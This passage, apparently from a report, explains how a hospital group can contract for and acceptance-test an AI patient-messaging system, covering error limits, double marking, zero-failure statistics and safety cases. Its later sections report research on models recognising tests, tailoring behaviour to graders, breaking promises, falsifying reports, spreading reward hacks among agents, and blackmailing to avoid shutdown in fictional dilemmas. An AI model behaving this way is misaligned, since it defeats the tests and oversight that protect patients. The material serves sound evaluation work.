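| Other messages that the system sends to a nurse as urgent | 5 in 100 non-urgent messages | About 2,500 |
| Excluded requests that the system answers itself | 1 in 200 excluded requests | 10 |
| Refusals to answer permitted questions | 3 in 100 messages | 1,500 |
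| Successful attempts to obtain another patient's data or an unapproved prescription | None in 500 attempts by hired testers | Does not apply |

The group could compare the limit on severe errors with its own staff's record. If staff currently make two such errors a month on the same kinds of message, a limit of five would allow the system to make care more dangerous. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that such comparisons also involve choices, such as whether to use the average human or the best one. In their example of skin cancer detection, a system that replaces dermatologists' check-ups has to outperform the dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner may not have to be as good.

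Urgent messages need their own row because they are rare. A system that never sent anything to a nurse would sort 49,800 of the 50,000 messages correctly, or 99.6%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues make the same point about an app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8% in detecting melanoma. An app that never found a melanoma might score about as well in the general population.

An average can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose that 2,500 of the monthly messages come from patients writing in a second language, and that the system makes a moderate error in one of every 100 answers to them, or 25 errors a month. If it makes such an error in one of every 2,000 answers to everyone else, it adds about 24 more. The total of 49 is within the limit of 50, although the first group faces 20 times the risk. The contract should therefore apply the limits to each important group of patients separately,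 which requires enough test messages from each.

The refusal limit is needed because a system that refused every request would meet all the limits on harmful answers. The two sides can price refusals the way plant contracts price missing kilowatts. They might set the guaranteed level at 3% and let the group reject the system above 8%. If the system refuses 5% of messages in the test, staff have to answer 1,000 more messages a month than the supplier promised. At $4 a message, the supplier would owe $4,000 a month. This gives the supplier a reason to make the system answer more questions, including some it should leave to staff. The testers must therefore check the safety limits on the same version they test for refusals.

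Deliberate misuse needs a separate test because ordinary messages will contain few attacks. Hired testers might pretend to be a patient's relative, or hide instructions to the model in a document they upload. Their results depend partly on their skill, so the contract should specify who they are and how long they have. The EU clauses also cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which can be innocent. For example, a mother might use her own account to ask about her child's medicine and receive advice meant for an adult.

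The rest of the test description follows the plant contract. Besides the dates already in the timetable, the parties agree on how many answers the doctors mark and how much allowance to make for chance. The hospital group supplies the messages, the doctors and the leaflets. If a leaflet is out of date and the system accurately repeats its advice, the group is responsible for the error.

A supplier may find these criteria too strict. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public buyers, warns that unrealistic expectations about accuracy can prolong negotiations or make them fail. If no supplier will agree to what the group considers a safe limit on severe errors, the group should probably not let the system answer those questions without approval.

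### Who marks the answers

Both sides can read a power station's output from the same meter, but assessing a medical answer requires a doctor's judgement, and competent doctors sometimes disagree. The contract therefore needs a marking guide with examples of severe, moderate and minor errors. Two doctors should mark each answer without seeing each other's marks.

The rule for disagreements between reviewers can decide whether a system passes. Suppose two doctors review the same 10,000 answers, so the limit for moderate errors is ten. One doctor finds 12 and the other finds nine, including seven that both found. The system passes with seven errors if both doctors must mark an error for it to count, but fails with 14 if one doctor's mark is enough. Both rules are defensible, so the parties should choose one before anyone knows the results.

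The hospital group might use a stricter rule for more dangerous errors. If either doctor marks an error as severe, that mark could stand unless a panel of other doctors unanimously rejects it. A third doctor could settle disagreements about moderate and minor errors. Frequent disagreement would suggest that the marking guide is unclear or that medical opinion is divided, and the group should use practice messages to finalize the guide before the performance tests.

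The doctors may also be harder or easier on a machine than on a colleague. The organisers can reduce this bias by mixing in staff answers and hiding who wrote which. They would also learn how often staff make the same errors. Another AI model could mark many more answers than the doctors have time for, but it might share the system's mistakes, so the doctors would have to check a sample of its marks.

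### Why the list is never complete

A power station has one main product, and engineers know most of the conditions under which it will run, but the hospital's system accepts anything a patient can type. A patient may ask to move an appointment because her arm has gone numb. Rescheduling is a permitted use, but the numbness may be an emergency.

The contract can exclude every use it does not permit, but the system still has to recognise when a message falls outside the permitted uses. It may fail on the unusual messages that nobody thought to test. The criterion for excluded requests measures only how the system responds to the kinds of request that the testers included.

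When the parties cannot know the requirements in advance, the Society for Computers & Law suggests a trial stage in a closed environment under a separate contract. The hospital group could run the system on a year of old messages and base its criteria on what goes wrong. This would improve the criteria, but a new medicine or an epidemic would soon bring messages unlike any in the records. Narrowing the system's use helps more, because a system that can only offer available appointment times, and also shows every message to staff, needs far fewer criteria than one that discusses side effects.

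### Safety cases

A buyer can also deal with an incomplete list by asking the supplier for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

For the hospital group, the main claim might be that the system is safe enough to answer routine messages from adult patients without approval while a nurse is on duty. The supplier would have to support this with narrower claims such as these:

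- Urgent messages reach a nurse. The evidence is the test of urgent messages, together with a separate filter that forwards every message containing words such as "chest pain", whatever the model makes of it.
- Advice about side effects comes only from approved leaflets. The evidence is the system's design and a check of its answers against the leaflets.
- Severe errors are rarer than the agreed limit. The evidence is the doctors' marks.
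- Staff can notice a problem and switch the system off within minutes. The evidence is a drill.

A list of criteria can show that the system stayed within its limits during the test. A safety case also has to explain why those limits are enough and what protects patients when a message is unlike anything in the test. The filter, for example, works on unanticipated messages as long as they contain one of its words. A safety case also makes assumptions explicit, such as that a nurse is on duty. If there is no nurse at night, the main claim does not cover the night, however good the test results are.

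A safety case can be wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review in 2009 found that those involved in preparing the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. An AI supplier that wants to be paid also has a reason to look for evidence in its own favour, and it may have to rely on the developer's claims about the model. The buyer also needs more expertise to judge a safety case than to check a list of criteria. A manager can compare a count of errors with a limit, but may not notice that a safety case omits a hazard.

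A safety case works poorly as the only condition for acceptance. Arbitrators can decide whether a system exceeded five severe errors in 50,000 answers much more easily than whether an argument was convincing, and a supplier on a fixed price will not want its payment to depend on whether the buyer is convinced. The numerical criteria could therefore decide acceptance, and the safety case could support the group's separate safety sign-off. The group might then have to pay for a system it considers too dangerous to switch on. To reduce this risk, the contract could list the claims the safety case must support and make the safety case part of the completion tests, when the testers already examine the manuals. If evidence for a claim is missing, the supplier would have to provide it before the system receives its first live message.

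## How much a passed test proves

The hospital group's criteria limit how often the system may go wrong across all the messages it answers, but the doctors can mark only a sample. Even if they find no harmful answers in the sample, the system may still give some. The two sides therefore need to know which failure rates a clean result rules out, and how many answers the doctors must mark to rule out the rates that matter.

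### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the system gives a harmful answer to a fraction p of all messages. The chance that it answers one randomly chosen message safely is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, meaning that a failure on one message doesn't change the chance of a failure on another, the chance of n safe answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.

To rule out a particular p, testers choose n so that a system with that failure rate would produce a clean run at most 5% of the time. Statisticians call this 95% confidence:

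(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time in which the hospital group receives that many messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | About 4 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 18 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 5 years |

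By the "rule of three", ruling out a small failure rate p with 95% confidence takes about 3/p clean trials, so n clean trials rule out rates above roughly 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this rule to public sets of prompts designed to provoke harmful outputs. The largest set it reviews has 2,100 prompts, and a clean result rules out only rates above 0.14%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would produce no harmful outputs on a popular set of 313 prompts 73.1% of the time.

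The hospital group allows at most one moderate error per 1,000 answers, so it could confirm this limit with 2,995 answers without a moderate error. But the true rate could still be just below 0.1%, which would mean almost 50 harmful answers a month.

To confirm that the system meets the limit of one severe error in 10,000 answers, the testers need 29,956 answers without a severe error. Patients send only about 20,000 messages during the 12 days of performance tests. If two doctors each spent a minute on every answer, they would need about 1,000 hours between them to mark all 29,956. The testers also need 299 urgent messages to confirm that the system misses fewer than one in 100. The group receives only 200 a month, so the testers would have to add some from its records.

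### Rejecting good systems and accepting bad ones

A test can reject a good system as well as accept a bad one. Suppose a supplier delivers a system with a true failure rate of 0.02%, a fifth of the 0.1% limit. Its chance of handling 2,995 messages without a failure is 0.9998²⁹⁹⁵, or about 55%, so it has about a 45% chance of failing the test. A supplier that understands this will raise its price or refuse the test.

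The parties can make the test fairer by marking more answers and allowing a few failures:

| Answers marked | Failures allowed | Chance that a system at 0.1% passes | Chance that a system at 0.02% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 5% | 55% |
| About 4,740 | 1 | 5% | 75% |
| About 10,500 | 5 | 5% | 98% |

The extra marking costs money, but it protects the supplier without making the test easier for a bad system. Applying the contract's limit directly to the sample is much more lenient. If the contract allows ten moderate errors in 10,000 answers, a system with a true rate of 15 in 10,000 passes about 12% of the time.

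Allowing repeat tests also makes a bad system more likely to pass. A system with a 0.1% failure rate has a 5% chance of passing a single zero-failure test, but about a 14% chance of passing at least one of three independent attempts (1 − 0.95³). The hospital group's timetable allows exactly three attempts, so a supplier whose corrections achieve nothing would have that 14% chance. To keep the overall chance at 5%, each attempt would need about 4,100 clean answers, and the contract would still need its limit on repeats.

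A tester who extends a failed test until the results look acceptable gives the system extra chances to pass. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) provide a stopping rule that avoids this in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. The rule gives an upper limit on the risk after every trial, and all of these limits hold together with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Testers can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop when the limit is low enough.

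### Similar test cases

Test messages are often not independent. A tester might write one question about the interaction between ibuprofen and another medicine, then reword it nine times. A system that gets the interaction wrong may fail all ten, so passing the last nine adds little evidence beyond passing the first.

Statisticians measure this similarity with a within-group correlation, which is 0 if the messages in a group are no more alike than any others and 1 if they always pass or fail together. For n messages in groups of m with correlation r, the equivalent number of independent messages is:

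n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

If 3,000 prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, they provide about as much information as 545 independent prompts (3,000 / 5.5). A clean run would then rule out only failure rates above about 0.55%, or roughly 275 harmful answers a month, instead of the 50 a month if all the prompts were independent. The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide for very rare failures.

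Real evaluations can be worse than this example. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for these calculations, cites earlier work in which the standard error, a measure of a result's uncertainty, more than tripled after correcting for repeated sampling of the same question. Tripling the standard error has the same effect as losing eight-ninths of the sample. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compares several ways of calculating the margin of error on simulated tests with grouped questions. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups was reliable at every sample size. Even without grouped questions, the standard textbook formula is useless for a clean run because it gives a margin of error of zero.

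The margin also depends on what the result is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, explains that accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on all questions of that kind need different estimates of uncertainty. The hospital group needs the second figure, so it should draw its test messages at random from real ones and treat messages from the same patient as a group.

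### Why a plant needs fewer trials

A power station that completes one 72-hour run has passed one trial. By the zero-failure rule, a single clean trial rules out only failure rates above 95%. Buyers still accept power stations on this kind of evidence because engineers know a great deal about them before the test starts.

Engineers can test equipment at a few demanding points and infer how it will perform at others because physical laws connect those conditions. A turbine's output changes smoothly with its load, so measurements at half and full load also indicate how it will perform at three-quarters. A boiler that passes a test above its working pressure will almost certainly hold at lower pressures.

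*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why this reasoning fails for software. A small change in the input can produce a completely different output. Software usually fails because of an unusual combination of events, and testers often have no equivalent of pressure that they can raise to create a safety margin.

Language models have the same problem. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A model may also answer the same request differently each time, because it chooses its words partly at random. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests harmfully when the researchers took only its most likely answer to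 each. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Plants have this advantage only where engineers understand the design. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the usual reliability calculations for hardware leave out design faults, and that strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to a part that cannot bear it. A plant's control software also has the same limits as any other software.

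### The limits of testing for very low failure rates

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test aircraft software by running it. The paper assumes the software may fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, or about once every 10 billion hours on average. At that rate, a single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

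Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that shows the practical basis for such requirements. If a critical system fails once in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

The faults that remain after testing are the ones that appear least often, so fixing faults during the tests doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experiment in which programmers had removed six faults from a program. Even if the improvement continued at the same rate, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

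Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than in normal use. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.32 years. An AI system that answers patients may not qualify, even though a computer can generate thousands of answers quickly, because somebody also has to decide whether each answer is correct. Butler and Finelli warn that this step often makes a test slower than normal operation.

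Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer starts with no relevant knowledge and the software has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this is one half, so a clean run gives only even odds of another clean run of the same length. After 2,995 safe answers, the hospital group would have even odds of a harmful answer within about two days, and a chance of 2,995 / 52,995, or about 6%, of a whole month without one.

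*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), by the same two authors, upholds their basic message but denies that they had set a fixed numerical limit. What testing can establish depends on the system and the available evidence, and faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. The question then is whether the test equipment and the method of judging the answers can be trusted. For instance, if an AI grader misses half of all harmful answers, 2,995 apparently clean answers rule out only harmful-answer rates above 0.2%.

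The hospital group doesn't need a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion. It could test a system against its maximum rate of severe errors within weeks, at considerable cost. The limits of testing matter more for a developer whose model serves thousands of hospitals, and for failures that could kill many people at once.

### Prior evidence, staged release and independent safeguards

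One reply to these arguments is that evaluators always know something about a system before they test it. In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states a limited belief, for example 90% confidence that the failure rate is below a certain figure, and combines it with the test results under the least favourable assumptions. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), fairly high prior confidence in a self-driving vehicle could reduce the required failure-free test driving to a feasible distance.

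The prior belief also needs evidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered a developer whose method has succeeded on every project. After n successes, an observer with no other knowledge should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this rule, a supplier that has delivered five safe systems would have a one in seven chance of failing with the sixth.

Staged release is a better option for the hospital group. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version for self-driving vehicles called confidence bootstrapping, in which early restrictions limit the risk while safe operation provides evidence for wider use. The group could first let the system answer 5% of messages without approval. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, it would send two or three harmful answers a month instead of 50. But the messages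 count as evidence only if doctors check the answers, since patients may not notice errors. Some patients are also exposed to the risk before that evidence exists. Littlewood and Strigini regard accepting weaker requirements at first as a social and political judgement about acceptable risk.

An AI system does not need to be as reliable itself if it has independent safeguards. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear industry guidelines that prohibit assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Achieving a lower failure rate requires separate protection.

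The hospital group's filter for words such as "chest pain" is a safeguard of this kind. If the model misses one urgent message in 100 and the filter misses one in 20, together they should miss one in 2,000. The testers would need 5,990 urgent messages without a miss, or 30 months' worth, to confirm that rate directly, but they could check the model and the filter separately with a few hundred.

Multiplying the two failure rates is correct only if the model and the filter fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify this assumption at very low failure rates, even for programs written by separate teams. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others. A message such as "I feel strange and my arm is heavy" may confuse the model and also contain none of the words the filter looks for. If the filter misses every message that the model misses,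 it adds no protection, and the combined failure rate stays at one in 100. The testers should therefore run both on the same messages and look for shared failures.

### Predicting rare failures from small samples

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information out of each test. The researchers estimate how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful answer, even if the model answers it safely on most attempts, then extrapolate from the ten riskiest prompts to the riskiest prompt in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. This could warn a developer of trouble ahead, but it is too imprecise for an acceptance test, since a forecast of five severe errors a month could mean 50. The method also assumes that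 the test prompts resemble those in actual use.

Other methods make the failure more common and then correct for the increase. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it produces harmful answers more often, then count each harmful answer for less the more the alteration raised its probability. Suppose the altered model gives 50 harmful answers in 500 attempts, and the alteration made each one 1,000 times likelier. The estimated rate for the original model is 50 / (500 × 1,000), or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of about this size from 500 samples.

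*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) instead compares a model before and after safety training and exaggerates the difference in the direction opposite to the training. With about 1,000 labelled answers and a scan that needed no labels, the method estimated failure rates down to about one in 100,000. Of the 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

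The hospital group cannot use either method itself. Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's internals, and Reichherzer and colleagues' method requires the full word-by-word probabilities from two versions of the model. The developer has both, so the supplier would have to get the estimates from the developer. The estimates would apply to particular prompts or sets of prompts, so the group would still need a representative sample of its patients' messages.

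A buyer can more easily replay old conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of its models (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They gave a new model the earlier part of each conversation, let it write the next reply, and had another model check the reply for misbehaviour. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The prediction was 21 times too low for one behaviour, in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but they were better for most behaviours whose rates had changed substantially.

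The hospital group receives about 600,000 messages a year and could replay them in the same way if an AI grader did most of the marking. But Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

Li and colleagues deal with kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. They tested their stopping rule on records of AI agents writing software, which contained 538 kinds of failure. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10%. When an AI grader did most of the labelling, the rule needed only 896 reliable labels but 8,943 sessions. That could suit a hospital, since its doctors' time costs far more than the system's answers.

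Their rule doesn't account for how much harm a failure does. Li and colleagues point out that no method based on sampling can limit the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage. If the group could not tolerate a certain failure even once, such as the system issuing a prescription on its own, the group should remove the system's ability to do that.

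## Faults that acceptance tests do not reveal

A failure rate measured in a test predicts the failure rate in use only if the system behaves the same way in both. Marking more answers reduces sampling error, but it can't show whether the system will behave the same way in use. The system may reach correct answers by a method that fails elsewhere, or its supplier may have fitted it to the test. The system may also detect the test, and the conditions of use may differ from those of the test.

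### Different workings, same test results

In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) had 16 language models act as suppliers, working as agents that could write files and run simulations. Each model received a description of a physical device with measurements of its behaviour, and had to deliver a simulation of the device built from standard components. The five devices were a mass on a spring, a sled with friction, an electric motor with a flywheel, a battery-powered drive train and a switching magnet. The magnet's measurements came from a laboratory, and those for the other four devices came from hidden reference simulations with added random noise. For these four, a delivery passed the behaviour test if its typical error never exceeded √2 (about 1.4) times the noise.

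One delivered simulation of the drive train had an error of only 1.03 times the noise and passed five further experiments that the researchers had kept secret. But its motor created energy, drawing 32.9 kilojoules of electrical energy in 20 seconds and delivering 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy.

Two equations explain how this fault escaped the test:

L × di/dt = U − R × i − k₁ × ω

torque = k₂ × i

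Here i is the current, ω the motor's speed, U the battery voltage, R the resistance and L the inductance. In a real motor of this type, k₁ and k₂ are equal. The agent fitted them separately and got 0.614 and 1.158. It also set U, R and L too low by about the same factor as k₁, so the factor cancelled out of the first equation and the current was correct. The torque was also correct, because it depends only on the current and k₂. The test measured current and speed, so more measurements of the same kind could not have revealed the error.

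A power balance reveals the fault. The motor converts electrical power of k₁ × i × ω into mechanical power of k₂ × i × ω, so it puts out k₂ / k₁ = 1.158 / 0.614, or about 1.89, times the power it takes in. Frochte and Schmidt ran this check on 68 simulations of the two devices that have a motor, and only this one failed. The fault was rare, but none of the behavioural tests could have caught it.

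Another weakness appeared when the researchers raised one property of the device, such as its mass, by half and made the same change in the delivered simulations. All 39 spring and motor simulations that had passed the behaviour test still matched the device. Of the 19 sled simulations that had passed, only six still matched, although most of the others missed narrowly. The original measurements did not determine how the sled's friction worked, so simulations that agreed on those measurements could disagree once the sled was changed. Frochte and Schmidt describe their checks as criteria for procurement, "not a safety certification".

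The hospital group could face the same problem with questions about side effects. One system might read the approved leaflet before each answer, while another answers from what its model learned in training. If the leaflets match what the model learned, both get full marks in April. When the group revises a leaflet in June, the second system keeps giving the old advice. The group could expose the difference by changing a few leaflets in a test copy of the system and checking whether the answers change.

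An acceptance test for a medical AI system could also look for contradictions between answers, much as a motor test checks that input power equals output power plus losses. A system that rates eight tablets of a drug a day as too many should not rate ten as safe. But no single law covers every medical answer the way conservation of energy covers every motor, so doctors would have to write many such checks and would still miss some faults.

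### Systems fitted to the test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. The software ran the emissions controls fully during tests, but the agency found that on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017.

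Regulators had standardised the test to treat all manufacturers alike. The car stood on rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds. This made results comparable but also made the test easy to recognise and prepare for.

Volkswagen's software was deliberate fraud, but an AI supplier can fit a system to a test without intending to deceive anyone, by improving it on examples that resemble the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened at Anthropic. Earlier tests had put models into fictional dilemmas in which they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an assistant refusing the harmful option.

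Training an AI assistant on cases like those in three tests of misbehaviour lowered its average rate of misbehaviour on them from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these lowered it to about 1%. But training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included similar dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail when tested for it, but still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

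Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked the model for advice. A much smaller set of these conversations improved the test score as much as training directly on cases like those in the test, and the resulting model did better in an audit. Because the conversations were so unlike the test, the improved score was better evidence of a general change in the model. The researchers still consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as a specific trick for getting round a model's safeguards.

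The hospital group's supplier would have a similar choice after a failed test. Suppose the doctors find 12 moderate errors in April, all about blood-pressure medicines. The supplier adds instructions about those medicines, and the system passes a test with similar questions in May. If the system made the errors because it ignores what else a patient is taking, it will still give dangerous advice about other medicines.

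### Systems that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to detect a test, but a language model may detect one from the messages it receives without being programmed to do so. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked the models which were which. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. A score of 0.89 means that, given one record of each kind, a model rates the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors.

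These scores show what models can do when asked, which may be more than they do unprompted. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* looked for unprompted awareness of being tested by translating Claude's internal activity into text. It reports signs of this awareness on 26% of the problems in a common coding test, and 16% of the time in a test of destructive actions such as deleting important files. The signs appeared less than 1% of the time in real conversations. In the destructive-actions test, Claude never said it suspected a test.

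Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models. It also found significant rates of awareness of being tested in Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, though these models do not always express it.

Whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is less clear. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews the conflicting evidence. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that a model's remarks about being tested had little effect on its behaviour, while Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, reports that adding a note to each prompt saying it was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the measured bias. This shows that an announced test can give a misleading result, but not that models usually change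 their behaviour in unannounced tests.

Some evaluators already refuse to rely on results that a model's awareness of being tested may have distorted. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment for the same reason.

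In an invented example, the hospital group's system makes a moderate error in 3 of every 1,000 answers to real patients, but it recognises 80% of the test messages as tests and makes no errors on those. The doctors would measure 0.2 × 3, or 0.6, moderate errors per 1,000 answers, which is within the limit of one. In use, the system would make 150 moderate errors a month instead of the permitted 50. Marking more test messages would make the measurement more precise but would not correct the underestimate.

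This example is probably too pessimistic about factual errors, since recognising a test doesn't give a model knowledge it lacks. It could more easily change how cautious the model is, such as whether it sends a doubtful message to a nurse. Models can also mistake real use for a test. In one of Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues' experiments, six models classified about half of real coding sessions as tests. A model that mistakes a real patient for an invented one might take less care.

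### Systems that favour their grader

A model may also learn to do whatever scores well. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores the model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that has learned to seek high scores and one that has learned to help the user will behave the same way as long as the grader rewards helpful behaviour.

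*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for reward-seeking, in which a model does what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. If the model is reward-seeking, the two copies should behave differently.

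In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

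The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. It also grew in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report. Tests of harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code, showed the same pattern, although the increase was small or uncertain in some of them.

These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages do not describe a product a hospital could buy. Still, an acceptance tester who saw only the late version's low rate of 9% might have called the model honest, even though its honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader wanted.

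In the hospital group's performance tests, the doctors grade the answers. If they grade accurately, a system that tailors its answers to its grader will give patients good answers during the test. If they tend to prefer confident, well-written answers, the system may already have habits that suit them, even if it learns nothing new during the test. After acceptance, nobody grades most of the answers, and Højmark and colleagues expect models that tailor their answers to graders to be least reliable when oversight is absent or flawed.

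### Conditions that the test leaves out

The hospital group's tests take place in April, so they would miss the winter's flu cases. The group can foresee that difference and add messages from past winters to the tests. It is harder to foresee how a system will change when it works alongside other AI agents.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Their instructions forbade them to write code merely to pass the tests. An agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed or reporting the fault, or cheat by producing the wrong answer that the test expected.

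When agents running the model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents running the same model into teams that shared a record of earlier work, labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same, so a test of single agents would have greatly underestimated cheating in teams that saw an accepted cheat.

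An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still copied it. Warnings from honest agents worked well before the system had accepted a cheat but much less well afterwards.

The effect also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, however, no agent cheated on the second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems, so the percentages may not apply to other work.

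Similar behaviour has occurred outside these experiments. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents working on mathematical proofs, one of which found a weakness in the proof checker. The platform automatically added that agent's accepted but worthless proofs to a shared library, where other agents found them, and the group soon appeared to have solved all 34 remaining problems. In another incident, agents picked up cheating methods from a shared message board. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is unclear how strongly cheating spread this way, because agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

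The hospital group's supplier might store every draft that staff approve and show the system similar ones as examples. If staff mistakenly approve a bad answer, the system could repeat it to other patients. Nobody has measured this for medical messages, but the group could test for it by placing a few wrong answers, labelled as approved, in a test copy of the store. The group should also run the performance tests with the store filled, as it will be in use.

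### Secret test sets

The simplest defence against fitting a system to the test is to keep the test messages secret, but the criteria should stay public. In Frochte and Schmidt's main study, 40 deliveries exceeded the error limit even on the data the agents had used for fitting, and 11 of the accompanying reports described the fit as close to the noise. The agents knew the noise level but not the limit. When the researchers repeated some of the failed tasks, 13 of 24 attempts passed with the limit stated, and none of nine passed without it.

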